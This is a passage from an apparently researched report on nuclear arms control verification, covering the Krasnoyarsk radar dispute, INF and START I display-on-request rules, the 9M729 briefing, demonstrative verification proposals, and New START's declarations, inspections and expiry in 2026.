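The legal case against Soviet encryption was also weak. The United States never ratified SALT II and made clear in 1981 that it would not. From then on, by the US government's own account, Soviet encryption violated a political commitment, not a legal duty.

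### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in Geneva to discuss doubts about compliance. They could raise any ambiguous situation, including unintended interference with national technical means, and agree on how to dismantle banned equipment. Each side could volunteer information. The commission also served the Interim Agreement, and SALT II would have had it maintain that treaty's database. It had no inspectors and could not rule on disputes.

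Some Soviet construction was ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged breaches of the Interim Agreement, and describes them as launch control facilities. The agreement banned new missile launchers, and from above a hole for a control post may look much like a hole for a missile. Private meetings suit this kind of question because the builder can explain or alter the structure without publicly backing down, and the other side doesn't have to publish its photographs.

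American officials disagreed about how well this had worked. The Carter administration acknowledged in 1979 that the Soviet Union had repeatedly exploited ambiguities in arms treaties, but said that in every case Washington had raised, the activity had stopped or later information had allayed the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, argued that Carter's officials had resolved their concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". Both accounts could be true of the same case, because a state that stops a doubtful activity after a private complaint may keep whatever it gained in the meantime.

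Perle also complained that the commission was a technical forum for discussing ambiguities, when the problem was violations. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the commission was particularly active under Carter and that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed it between 1981 and 1985. Mayhew and colleagues, drawing on the later collapse of the INF Treaty, recommend raising doubts early and privately, because governments find it harder to change position once a dispute is public. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar became public after private talks failed to resolve it.

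### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be at the border and face outward, because an inland radar could also track incoming warheads and direct interceptors against them, which officials called battle management. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explains that large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence network. A radar in the wrong place would therefore be an early sign that a state was preparing a banned national defence.

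An American satellite first detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, several years after construction began. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. The radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The dispute was about its purpose, because the treaty allowed large radars anywhere if they tracked objects in space or served as national technical means. No one accused the Soviet Union of hiding the radar from satellites.

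The Soviet commissioner, Viktor Starodubov, claimed both exemptions, saying that the radar would track manned spacecraft and help check compliance with obligations in outer space. When the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop, Starodubov called the charge "groundless". Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, describes the exchange from a secret American report that officials had leaked to the *Washington Times*.

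Ellis replied that a radar in that location and facing that direction could not observe the launch or landing of Soviet manned spacecraft. It closely resembled radars that the Soviet side had identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The January 1984 report called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later the administration dropped the qualification.

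American and British experts were less united on what the radar was for. *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985) reports that a British assessment found battle management unlikely and space tracking plausible. But even the doubters thought early warning was the most likely purpose. In their view, the Soviet Union had tried two sites on the northern tundra, found it could not maintain stations there, and moved inland to be near a railway. Senior American officials objected that the inland site gave up about six minutes of a 22-minute warning.

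The radar was still illegal, because the treaty banned inland early-warning radars even if they could never direct an interceptor. By the end of 1986, at least one Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty.

Other countries had evidence besides American intelligence. In April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a photograph from a Swedish company that sold satellite images. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the photograph appeared to confirm the American charge.

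In September, the Soviet Union let three members of Congress, four congressional staff and two scientists spend four hours at the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that the visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought home concrete samples. They judged the radar shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They found no reinforcement against a nuclear blast, which a radar would need to direct a defence during a war.

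The delegation concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The treaty banned deploying such radars, and an unfinished one had arguably not been deployed, but this was a generous reading. Satellites had already established where the radar stood, which way it faced and what it resembled, and nothing inside the buildings could change those facts. The visit did strengthen the case that the radar was not meant for battle management, because the delegation's photographs supported sceptics' earlier argument that it was unprotected. The State Department replied that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter.

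*Reference note*, a Soviet memorandum from February 1987, suggests how Moscow thought about such invitations. In it, Velikhov proposed showing a group of American scientists and journalists a laser site at Sary Shagan, because the equipment there matched the Soviet account and seeing it would discredit an American charge. The commander of air defence objected that visitors might guess at future plans. Velikhov answered that the group would be small, the invitation would come without warning, and the trip would take four hours including travel. A host can offer the visits it expects to benefit from, so a clean result is weaker evidence than if the observer had chosen the site.

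Soviet leaders next tried to trade the radar away. In November 1987, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues wrote a paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which accused the United States of breaking the same article with new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The complaint had some basis, since neither place is on the edge of American territory, but Washington said it was modernising radars it already had there. As a last resort, the paper suggested dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both sides gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, but still maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

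Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989 that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes him as saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. He also implied that the military had misled the leadership. His explanation is only partly convincing, because he had signed the 1987 paper that dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased. Its signatories probably already knew that this accusation was different.

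Neither the satellite pictures nor the visit was enough to make Moscow give up the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* notes that the United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling it would open the way to one. Iklé had doubted that democracies would punish a violator after detection. In this case Washington withheld a treaty that the Soviet leadership wanted, although the pressure took six years and a change of leaders in Moscow to work.

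### The clause in later treaties

The INF Treaty and START I kept the ban on interference even though they added inspections, and New START repeated it in 2010. New START's expiration in 2026 left the United States and Russia without agreed limits on their long-range arsenals and ended their duty not to obstruct each other's satellites in counting them.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment in Uppsala's dataset of 33 treaties are in bilateral treaties. Some multilateral treaties also have such rules. Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, forbids interference with national or multinational technical means. It also forbids concealment that impedes them, except for cover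 used in normal training, maintenance or operations. Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, forbids interference with national technical means and with the treaty's own verification system.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that protecting national technical means in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel. Negotiators could still start from the wording of these two treaties.

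## INF and START I: displaying missiles and bombers on request

A ban on concealment does little to expose a missile that its owner keeps in a garage for ordinary reasons, such as bad weather. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the INF Treaty to the Senate, explains that earlier agreements had prohibited only "deliberate" concealment, whereas this one prohibited any concealment that impeded verification by national technical means. The treaty still allowed normal cover, including weather shelters, in the areas where the two sides kept the banned missiles before destroying them. The negotiators also added a new right to have certain garages opened.

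### How the INF display worked

A road-mobile missile is harder to count than one in a silo because its crew can drive its launch vehicle away or park it under a roof. The Soviet Union had two such missiles that were easy to confuse: the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike, and the same plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, had assembled both. American inspectors could visit SS-25 bases that had once held SS-20s, but not other SS-25 bases, where an SS-20 in a garage would have been hidden from both inspectors and satellites.

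Article XII, in the text that Reagan Library (1987) reproduces, set out a procedure for bases of this kind:

1. The requesting state names one base. It sends the request through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a communication link that the two governments agreed on in 1987.
2. Within six hours, the host opens the roofs of all the launcher garages at that base, brings out every launcher with its missile and leaves them uncovered in the open.
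3. The roofs stay open and the launchers stay in place until twelve hours after the host received the request.

Each side could make six requests per calendar year, and only one base at a time had to be on display. If the crew used its full six hours to prepare, that left six hours for satellites to photograph the base. The requesting state chose when to ask, so it could wait for a clear forecast and a well-timed satellite pass.

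A photograph would show how many launchers were at the base and whether any garage was empty. Analysts could also compare the size and outline of each launcher with the technical data on the SS-20 the Soviet Union had supplied under the treaty. Recognising the type mattered more than the count because the treaty allowed SS-20s only at listed sites until they were destroyed, so even one at an SS-25 base would have been a violation.

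Satellites could not see the missiles because they stayed in their launch canisters. The treaty partly addressed this by counting any canister of the type used for a banned ballistic missile as a missile, unless its owner could prove it did not contain one.

A cheater could keep SS-20s away from the named base, or drive them out during the six hours of warning and risk a satellite seeing the convoy. Either way, it would lose its most convenient hiding place, a guarded garage on a base with similar missiles and crews who knew how to handle them.

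Both sides formally had this right, but the White House noted that the United States had no bases to which it applied. The right would lapse when a treaty on strategic weapons entered into force or after three years, whichever came first.

### The wider rules in START I

START I made this narrow arrangement general. The table compares the INF terms with those in the US State Department's *START Treaty*.

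| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Requests allowed | Six per calendar year | Seven a year, no more than two for the same base |
| Weapons covered | Road-mobile ballistic missiles with ranges over 5,500 km | Road-mobile and rail-mobile ICBM launchers, and heavy bombers |
| Road-mobile launchers per request | All those at one base | Those in chosen parts of one base, up to 10% of the deployed force |
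| Bombers per request | None | All those at one air base that can readily move |
| Display starts | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
| Display ends | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Position of road-mobile launchers | Completely out of the garage | Next to the garage or halfway out |

Satellites still had at least six hours to take pictures, but the host had twice as long to prepare, which also gave a cheater twice as long to move things. The garage roofs had to stay open throughout. According to the American government's analysis, published by the Federation of American Scientists, both sides therefore had to build garages with roofs that could open.

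START I limited weapons rather than banning them outright, so numbers mattered more. It therefore set rules that made the photographs easier to interpret. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. An area could not have garage space for more launchers than its owner had declared there.

If a state has declared nine launchers in one area and a display shows six, the other three may be out on exercises. START I did not limit how many launchers could leave for routine training and maintenance, as long as they stayed inside a larger deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. A display of ten launchers would be much harder to explain. Displays were therefore good at detecting extra launchers inside the smaller area, but a cheater could keep extra ones outside it.

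Spare missiles were another gap, because a photograph of a launcher doesn't show whether a warehouse holds more missiles for it. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* later criticized New START for this, arguing that a counted SS-25 launcher could travel with any number of uncounted reloads. START I banned rapid-reload systems and required a unique serial number on every mobile ICBM, but satellites could not check compliance with either rule from a display.

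The host had to bring every movable bomber at the chosen base out of its hangar. Within 12 hours of the request, it also had to list any that stayed inside because of maintenance or operations. A cheater could list a bomber it wanted to hide, but the other side could compare the list with later photographs. START I also required bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles to be based separately from other bombers, so the wrong variant at a base could reveal a violation. Each side had to exhibit the different variants to the other's inspectors, who could learn how to distinguish them.

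Displaying a missile in the open also exposes it to attack. START I reduced this risk by exposing at most a tenth of a state's road-mobile force at once, and by letting the state suspend displays when it dispersed its forces in a crisis, which is when the other side might have wanted them most. The treaty did not limit how often or for how long a state could do this, although the two sides agreed that such dispersals would be rare. Once a dispersal ended, the other side had thirty days to make up to two requests beyond its annual quota.

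Woolf records that displays took place under both treaties, but the treaty terms give only an upper limit on how often. The INF Treaty's thirteen years of inspections ended in May 2001, so the treaty must have taken effect in mid-1988, and the right to request displays expired in mid-1991. Those three years spanned parts of four calendar years, so each side could make at most 24 requests. START I was in force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009, according to *A new START to begin with* (2024), so each side could make up to 105 regular requests. Neither treaty required displays during the roughly three and a half years in between.

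### The watch at Votkinsk

A display shows what is at a base on one day, but not how many missiles a factory is making. The INF Treaty therefore let each side station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's plants. American inspectors lived near the Votkinsk plant, which could still legally assemble SS-25s but not SS-20s. Soviet inspectors watched Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made both stages of the banned Pershing II.

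The two plants were not really comparable. The rule applied to any plant assembling a missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned type. The treaty required a country without such a plant, like the United States, to open a former missile plant instead. The United States therefore hosted Soviet inspectors mainly so that it could have its own at Votkinsk.

Monitoring at a plant could last up to thirteen years, and the host had to enable the other side to install a permanent monitoring system within six months. Six displays a year kept the roofs open for a total of 36 to 72 hours, while monitoring at a plant ran for all 8,760 hours of the year. It also required resident foreign staff in both countries, with housing, equipment and escorts.

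A missile has to leave the factory at some point, and sneaking it past inspectors at the gate is much harder than keeping it out of a photograph taken on a known day. But the inspectors could not have detected an SS-20 that had left the plant before they arrived. Opening the garages at SS-25 bases addressed that risk. Because the two measures covered different ways of cheating, the cheap displays were still worth having alongside the expensive inspections.

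START I used the same method to count new mobile ICBMs. It kept the monitoring at Votkinsk and added monitoring at Pavlograd in Ukraine, while the monitored American plant was now the one at Promontory, also in Utah. A cheater's best option was to build missiles somewhere else. START I let inspectors check for secret assembly at three other named plants in each country, including the one at Magna, but they could not demand entry to an unlisted factory.

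### The 9M729 display

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to Patriot Park, near Moscow, to see the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. No treaty required the display. Washington had accused Russia, under both Obama and Trump, of breaking the INF Treaty with this missile, and in October 2018 Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty. According to The Diplomat's *Russia holds briefing on alleged INF treaty busting missile* (2019), the visitors saw the missile's launcher and canister, but saw the missile outside its canister only in a slideshow.

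The ministry described the 9M729 as an updated 9M728, a missile already in service. According to Janes' *Russian MoD details 9M729 GLCM* (2019), the ministry said the new missile was longer because it had a more powerful warhead and more accurate guidance. The launcher was new because it carried four missiles instead of two. Russian officials said that the missile's range did not exceed 500 kilometres and that nobody could readily modify it to fly further.

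Visitors could not determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. The INF Treaty defined the range of a new cruise missile as the greatest distance it could cover, in its standard design mode, before running out of fuel. That distance depends on how much fuel the missile carries, how efficiently its engine burns the fuel, and how heavy and streamlined the missile is. From the outside, a visitor could measure only the space available. A longer missile might hold a bigger warhead, as Russia said, or more fuel.

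The measurements did not help Russia's case much. The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* says the canister was about 7.9 metres long and just over 50 centimetres across. That is only about 15 centimetres shorter than the RK-55, a Soviet cruise missile that the INF Treaty required Moscow to destroy, so the canister could have held a missile nearly as long as a banned one. This was only a reason for suspicion, because missiles of similar size can have very different ranges.

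A flight test in front of witnesses might not have settled the matter either. Under the treaty, a new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, but a cruise missile's range was the farthest it could fly. A 480-kilometre flight with a partly filled tank would therefore not have shown a cruise missile's range.

American officials stayed away, according to an unnamed source in TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. An AFP report carried by SpaceWar says just over 20 foreign military officials attended, and the Russian ministry said none came from a NATO country. The most likely reason for the American absence is that Washington's accusation concerned the missile's range, which the display could not resolve. Attending might also have made the event look like a mutually accepted test. But an administration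 that had already decided to leave the treaty had little reason to look for contrary evidence, so its absence is better evidence about the politics than about the missile.

Russia replied by presenting the briefing as proof of its good faith. The ministry called it "voluntary transparency" in a statement published in Polygon Journal's *Russian Defence Ministry briefs military attaches with presentation of 9M729 missile*, and Moscow continued to insist that the missile was legal. The United States still gave formal notice of withdrawal ten days after the briefing, on 2 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

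### What makes a display hard to stage

A display is evidence of compliance only if a violator would find it harder to stage than a complier would. At the garage, a complier only had to open the roof, while a violator also had to move its banned missiles elsewhere at short notice. The Patriot Park display was not evidence of compliance, because Russia could have shown exactly the same launcher, canister and slides just as easily whether or not its 9M729 was legal.

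Russia also picked the object, the place and the date, whereas under the INF Treaty's display rules the United States picked the base. Even a genuine 500-kilometre missile, fully dismantled, would have shown only that Russia owned one such missile. Choosing a missile from a deployed unit at short notice would have been a better test, but visitors would still have needed to measure the fuel tank and know how the engine performed.

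START I's rules for destroying silos show that a display can be very hard to fake. *START I*, an American legal analysis of the treaty, explains that the owner had to remove the silo door and either dig out the top of the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The hole then had to remain visible to satellites for 90 days. A silo could not still work beneath such a hole, so the treaty did not use inspectors for this task.

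Vehicles were less reliable evidence of destruction. After the Soviet Union had cut up SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty, it welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. It wanted to reuse them for economic purposes, so this was not necessarily an attempt to rebuild launchers, but it showed that displaying a destroyed launcher is of little use if the owner can easily reverse the destruction. START I therefore required owners to shorten the chassis of a destroyed road-mobile launcher by at least 0.78 metres and banned them from reattaching the pieces.

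### Demonstrative verification

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, propose that a state could organise its own displays even without a treaty partner to request them. They wrote the report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and call the idea "demonstrative verification". The state makes a specific public commitment, publishes a procedure for proving its compliance, and carries out the procedure where commercial satellites can see it. They cite the 9M729 briefing in warning that voluntary openness can be challenged when the state offering it controls what others see. Their procedure is meant to remove some of that control.

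In their main example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them:

1. It publishes a list of all 300 silos, and privately writes a second list of 200 that are empty.
2. It converts each entry on the private list into a hash, a code that nobody can work backwards from but that anyone can check once they know the entry. It publishes the 200 hashes, after which it can't alter the entries without being caught.
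3. Every six months, on a date fixed in advance, it demonstrates that one silo is empty. A day beforehand, a public source of random numbers picks two entries, and the state reveals which silos they are. A random choice between the two decides which one it will open. The source could be a EuroMillions lottery draw or a service run by the University of Chile.
4. The state opens the silo for satellites to photograph.

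The random draw replaces the requesting state's choice under the INF Treaty. Patton and Podvig admit that satellites may have trouble seeing to the bottom of a silo, even when it is lit. They suggest that leaving the cover open for a long time may be proof enough, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment and a state is unlikely to expose them to the weather. This passes the test well, since leaving the cover open burdens a complier little but could ruin a violator's missile. Where a silo cannot stay open for long, they propose livestreaming the opening and painting a pattern on the ground nearby so that satellites could later confirm the location.

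Cheating is easier with the list. Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos, leaving only 150 silos empty when it must list 200. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a 25% chance of revealing one, and four demonstrations have a 68% chance of revealing at least one. The state could instead unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig point out that this would take 100 operations every six months, which others would probably notice.

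But a cheater could do better by listing 50 of its empty silos twice. Every silo it had to open would then really be empty. Patton and Podvig propose drawing two entries each time so that a repeated silo might come up twice, but they concede that the chance is small (1 in 398 in this example). If the state issued a new list before each demonstration, which the scheme allows, the chance of catching it within ten years would be only about 5%. Passing the demonstrations would therefore be very weak evidence that a state wasn't cheating in this way. Requiring a cryptographic proof that all 200 entries were different, without revealing them, would probably solve the problem.

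The day's notice is also generous. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing a missile's warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile itself several more. By these estimates, a practised crew might be able to empty a silo in a day, although Patton and Podvig conclude that a day is too short. A shorter gap between the draw and the opening would be safer.

One proposal is to try the procedure on one of the roughly 50 American silos that have no missile. China might also find it useful. Independent experts believe that China has recently built about 350 silos and loaded only around 30. It could show that most of the others are empty without revealing which silos are loaded.

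Their other nuclear example is a bunker full of stored warheads. The state places heavy barriers, perhaps concrete blocks with metal reflectors, in front of the doors, and radar satellites check whether anyone has moved them. A state that kept its warheads inside would only have to leave the barriers alone, while one that secretly took them out would have to put the barriers back almost exactly where they were, possibly to within millimetres. Patton and Podvig propose field experiments to find out how small a movement the satellites can detect. Even perfect monitoring would show only that nothing had come out through those doors since the barriers went up, not that the bunker had ever held warheads.

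## New START: declarations with and without inspections

A barrier in front of a bunker can show that nothing has come out, but only the owner can say what went in. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, made each side say what it had and let the other check a small sample of the answers. The treaty text, published as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave the two sides seven years to meet three limits:

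- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

The warhead limit was the hardest to check. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true number. New START instead counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, on each deployed missile. A bomber counted as one warhead regardless of its load. The new rule made the count more accurate for missiles, but satellites cannot see re-entry vehicles because they sit under the missile's nose cone.

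### What each side declared

Every six months, each side sent the other an updated database. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the warhead figures in the database: the overall total, the totals on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base.

Between updates, each side had to notify the other when a weapon changed location or status. Suppose a crew unloaded a submarine's 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, for a long overhaul. The notice would let the other side subtract 64 warheads, which matters when the total is close to the limit. Notices also helped analysts decide where to point their satellites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that American inspectors were no longer stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, but Russia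 had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left it.

Each missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, which the owner was not allowed to change. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner to repeat a missile's identifier on its canister and, once the missile was deployed, on or near its launcher. The owner made the tags with its own technology, so it could have given two missiles the same number. Inspectors could then have detected the duplicate by reading that number at two bases with no notice of a move between them.

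All this was cheap, and a state could have lied in any part of it. Inspections made lying risky. Each side could carry out up to ten a year at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites, such as storage facilities and bases that the owner had declared closed. Counting warheads at a missile base took four steps:

1. The inspectors named the base.
2. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile there.
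3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host exposed its front section under a cover, and the inspectors counted the bumps.

The order mattered because the host had to commit to its declaration before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on 20 of them. Each random count has a 5% chance of finding an extra warhead, and ten counts a year have a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the state cheats on 200 missiles, ten counts will almost certainly expose it. These spot checks are therefore good at detecting large violations but only moderately good at detecting small ones.

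### One missile in the wrong place

Suppose, in another invented case, that a state has declared 20 of its bases closed. Inspectors visit one, find a missile in a canister, and look up the number on its tag in the database. If the database lists the missile at another base, the state may have sent a notice late or made a clerical error. The treaty also allowed spare missiles up to 30 days in transit between facilities. If the number is not in the database, the state has a missile that it did not declare.

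One unlisted missile has little military importance, but finding it on a random inspection suggests that the state is hiding missiles at other bases too. If there are 20 bases, a random visit has a 5% chance of finding a missile if the state is hiding missiles at one base, and a 50% chance if it is hiding them at ten. An observer who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now consider the second 91% likely. The finding would be weaker evidence about the other bases if a satellite or an informer had led the inspectors to this one.

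With a declaration, a single item can be enough to show that something is wrong. Without one, the owner could say that the same missile was one of its 700 legal missiles, and the observer would have to find 701 at the same time to show otherwise.

The list had gaps that a cheater could use. Inspectors could not examine canisters on the roads between separate parts of a site unless the canisters entered an inspection area during the visit. Mobile launchers could also leave a base after inspectors named it, because the host had an hour before it had to freeze movement there. According to a book by Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, cited in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), American inspectors saw that this was often long enough for Russia to drive its launchers out. Such departures were legal because the treaty did not require notice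 when launchers went out on patrol.

### How the checks fell away

The checks stopped in stages, which gives some idea of what each contributed. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty*, an NBC News report. The treaty's joint commission last met in October 2021, and Russia suspended its cooperation with inspections in August 2022. Data and notifications continued until 28 February 2023, when Russia notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty.

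According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), Russia said it could not separate arms control from the war in Ukraine and other hostile Western actions. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's central limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, which Russia refused. The United States then stopped sharing its own data in March and its notifications in June.

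The State Department continued to report on Russian compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* quotes the department's findings for 2022, and Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes its findings for mid-2023.

| Date | What the United States still had | What the State Department concluded |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Its own intelligence, Russian data and notifications | Russia was probably under the warhead limit, but the data were less certain without inspections |
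| July 2023 | Its own intelligence and data from before the suspension | Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, but American confidence would fall over time |
| End of 2024 | Its own intelligence and data almost two years old | Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year |

The State Department published its last conclusion in January 2025 and expressed high confidence in the first part. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads all year, and it called this a serious compliance concern. It did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security.

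The difference between the two parts makes sense given what satellites can detect. Morić and Korda note that digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, private analysts using satellite images took two months to reveal hundreds of new silos in northern China. Adding a warhead to an existing missile requires no new silo. In March 2022, Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. One more warhead on each of 77 missiles would have put it over the limit, and the State Department says Russia was close to the limit in its last update.

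Morić and Korda take the January 2025 judgement as evidence that remote monitoring could detect significant violations, particularly in the number of missiles and bombers, for at least two years after the last inspection. The gap was longer, since inspections had stopped in 2020. But satellites aren't known to have caught a large violation in those years, so the record doesn't show how well they would have done. American analysts also had twelve years of declarations to compare with the satellite pictures, the first nine of them accompanied by inspections. They would have known much less about a country that had never declared anything.

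A critic at the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, asked how the State Department could call a possible excess "small" if it could no longer monitor compliance. The word choice is fair to challenge, because the public report doesn't explain how the government estimated the excess and leaves the details to a classified annex. A plausible answer is that analysts could rule out a large excess without being able to measure a small one. To load hundreds of extra warheads, a state would have to open many missiles, and someone would probably notice the work, whereas loading ten might escape notice.

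The State Department admitted that renewed inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads. But it said they supplied information that national technical means could not provide alone, and that the risk of a spot check discouraged false declarations.

Russia's refusal to cooperate was only weak evidence that it had exceeded the warhead limit. It stopped cooperating with inspections in August 2022 and stopped sending data and notifications about six months later. Both steps came during a confrontation over Ukraine, and Russia might well have taken them even if it was within the limit. The State Department found that Russia had breached its duties to admit inspectors and send data, but did not conclude from this that it had too many warheads.

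### Since February 2026

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. In July 2025, President Trump said it was not an agreement anyone would want to expire. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. The United States did not accept the offer.

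Since then, most of the two governments' public statements have been about who should join the next treaty. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would seek talks with both Russia and China, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. In July, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's end. He said that the United States wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", probably meaning stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss extending the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China.

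Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October he said that Moscow could not ignore the British and French arsenals. France had announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, China was still reluctant to join negotiations, citing its much smaller arsenal, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Afterwards, Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported for Sputnik that the three leaders had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war. Even if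 the report is accurate, such a statement contains nothing the three countries could verify by counting.

The two countries may still exchange some routine information. In November 2025, Morić and Korda noted that the countries continued to warn each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

### Inspections by satellite

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote their proposal three months before the treaty expired. They thought Russia was unlikely to readmit inspectors soon, so they proposed an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits, restore data exchanges and notifications, and replace inspections with displays for satellites. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement. Their main precedent is SALT II, which both sides observed for years without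 inspections.

The proposal calls these displays "cooperative technical means". Unlike national technical means, which need only the other side's restraint, they need its active help. The idea resembles the open garage roofs of the INF Treaty, but it covers every kind of long-range launcher and, more ambitiously, the warheads.

For silos, the observing state would choose a launcher and name a time window, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. The host would open the hatches of a submarine in port in the same way. It could first cover any equipment inside that the agreement did not limit. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. A short window would therefore make it hard to empty a loaded silo before the display, and satellites that passed over more than once every 12 hours would have a good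 chance of seeing the cranes and trucks.

It is less certain whether a satellite could see the missile. In the sharpest widely available commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. In one such image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda can see five bumps, but they cannot tell whether these are missile canisters or seals that keep water out of empty tubes. American spy satellites take sharper pictures. In 2019, Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and private analysts worked out that each pixel covered 10 centimetres or less. Morić and Korda think that satellites this sharp could probably tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good conditions. The host could help by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover or placing radar reflectors in empty silos.

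Morić and Korda propose painting large codes on bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts could identify them from space. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch an air base while software counted the aircraft. On a clear day, an optical satellite would photograph the codes and analysts would compare them with the declared list. To be seven pixels high, a letter would have to be about two metres tall in 30-centimetre imagery, or 70 centimetres tall in 10-centimetre imagery. A launcher may not have room for a code that size, so they suggest a simpler mark for each base, which crews could cover when they went on patrol. Analysts could then count the launchers but not tell them apart.

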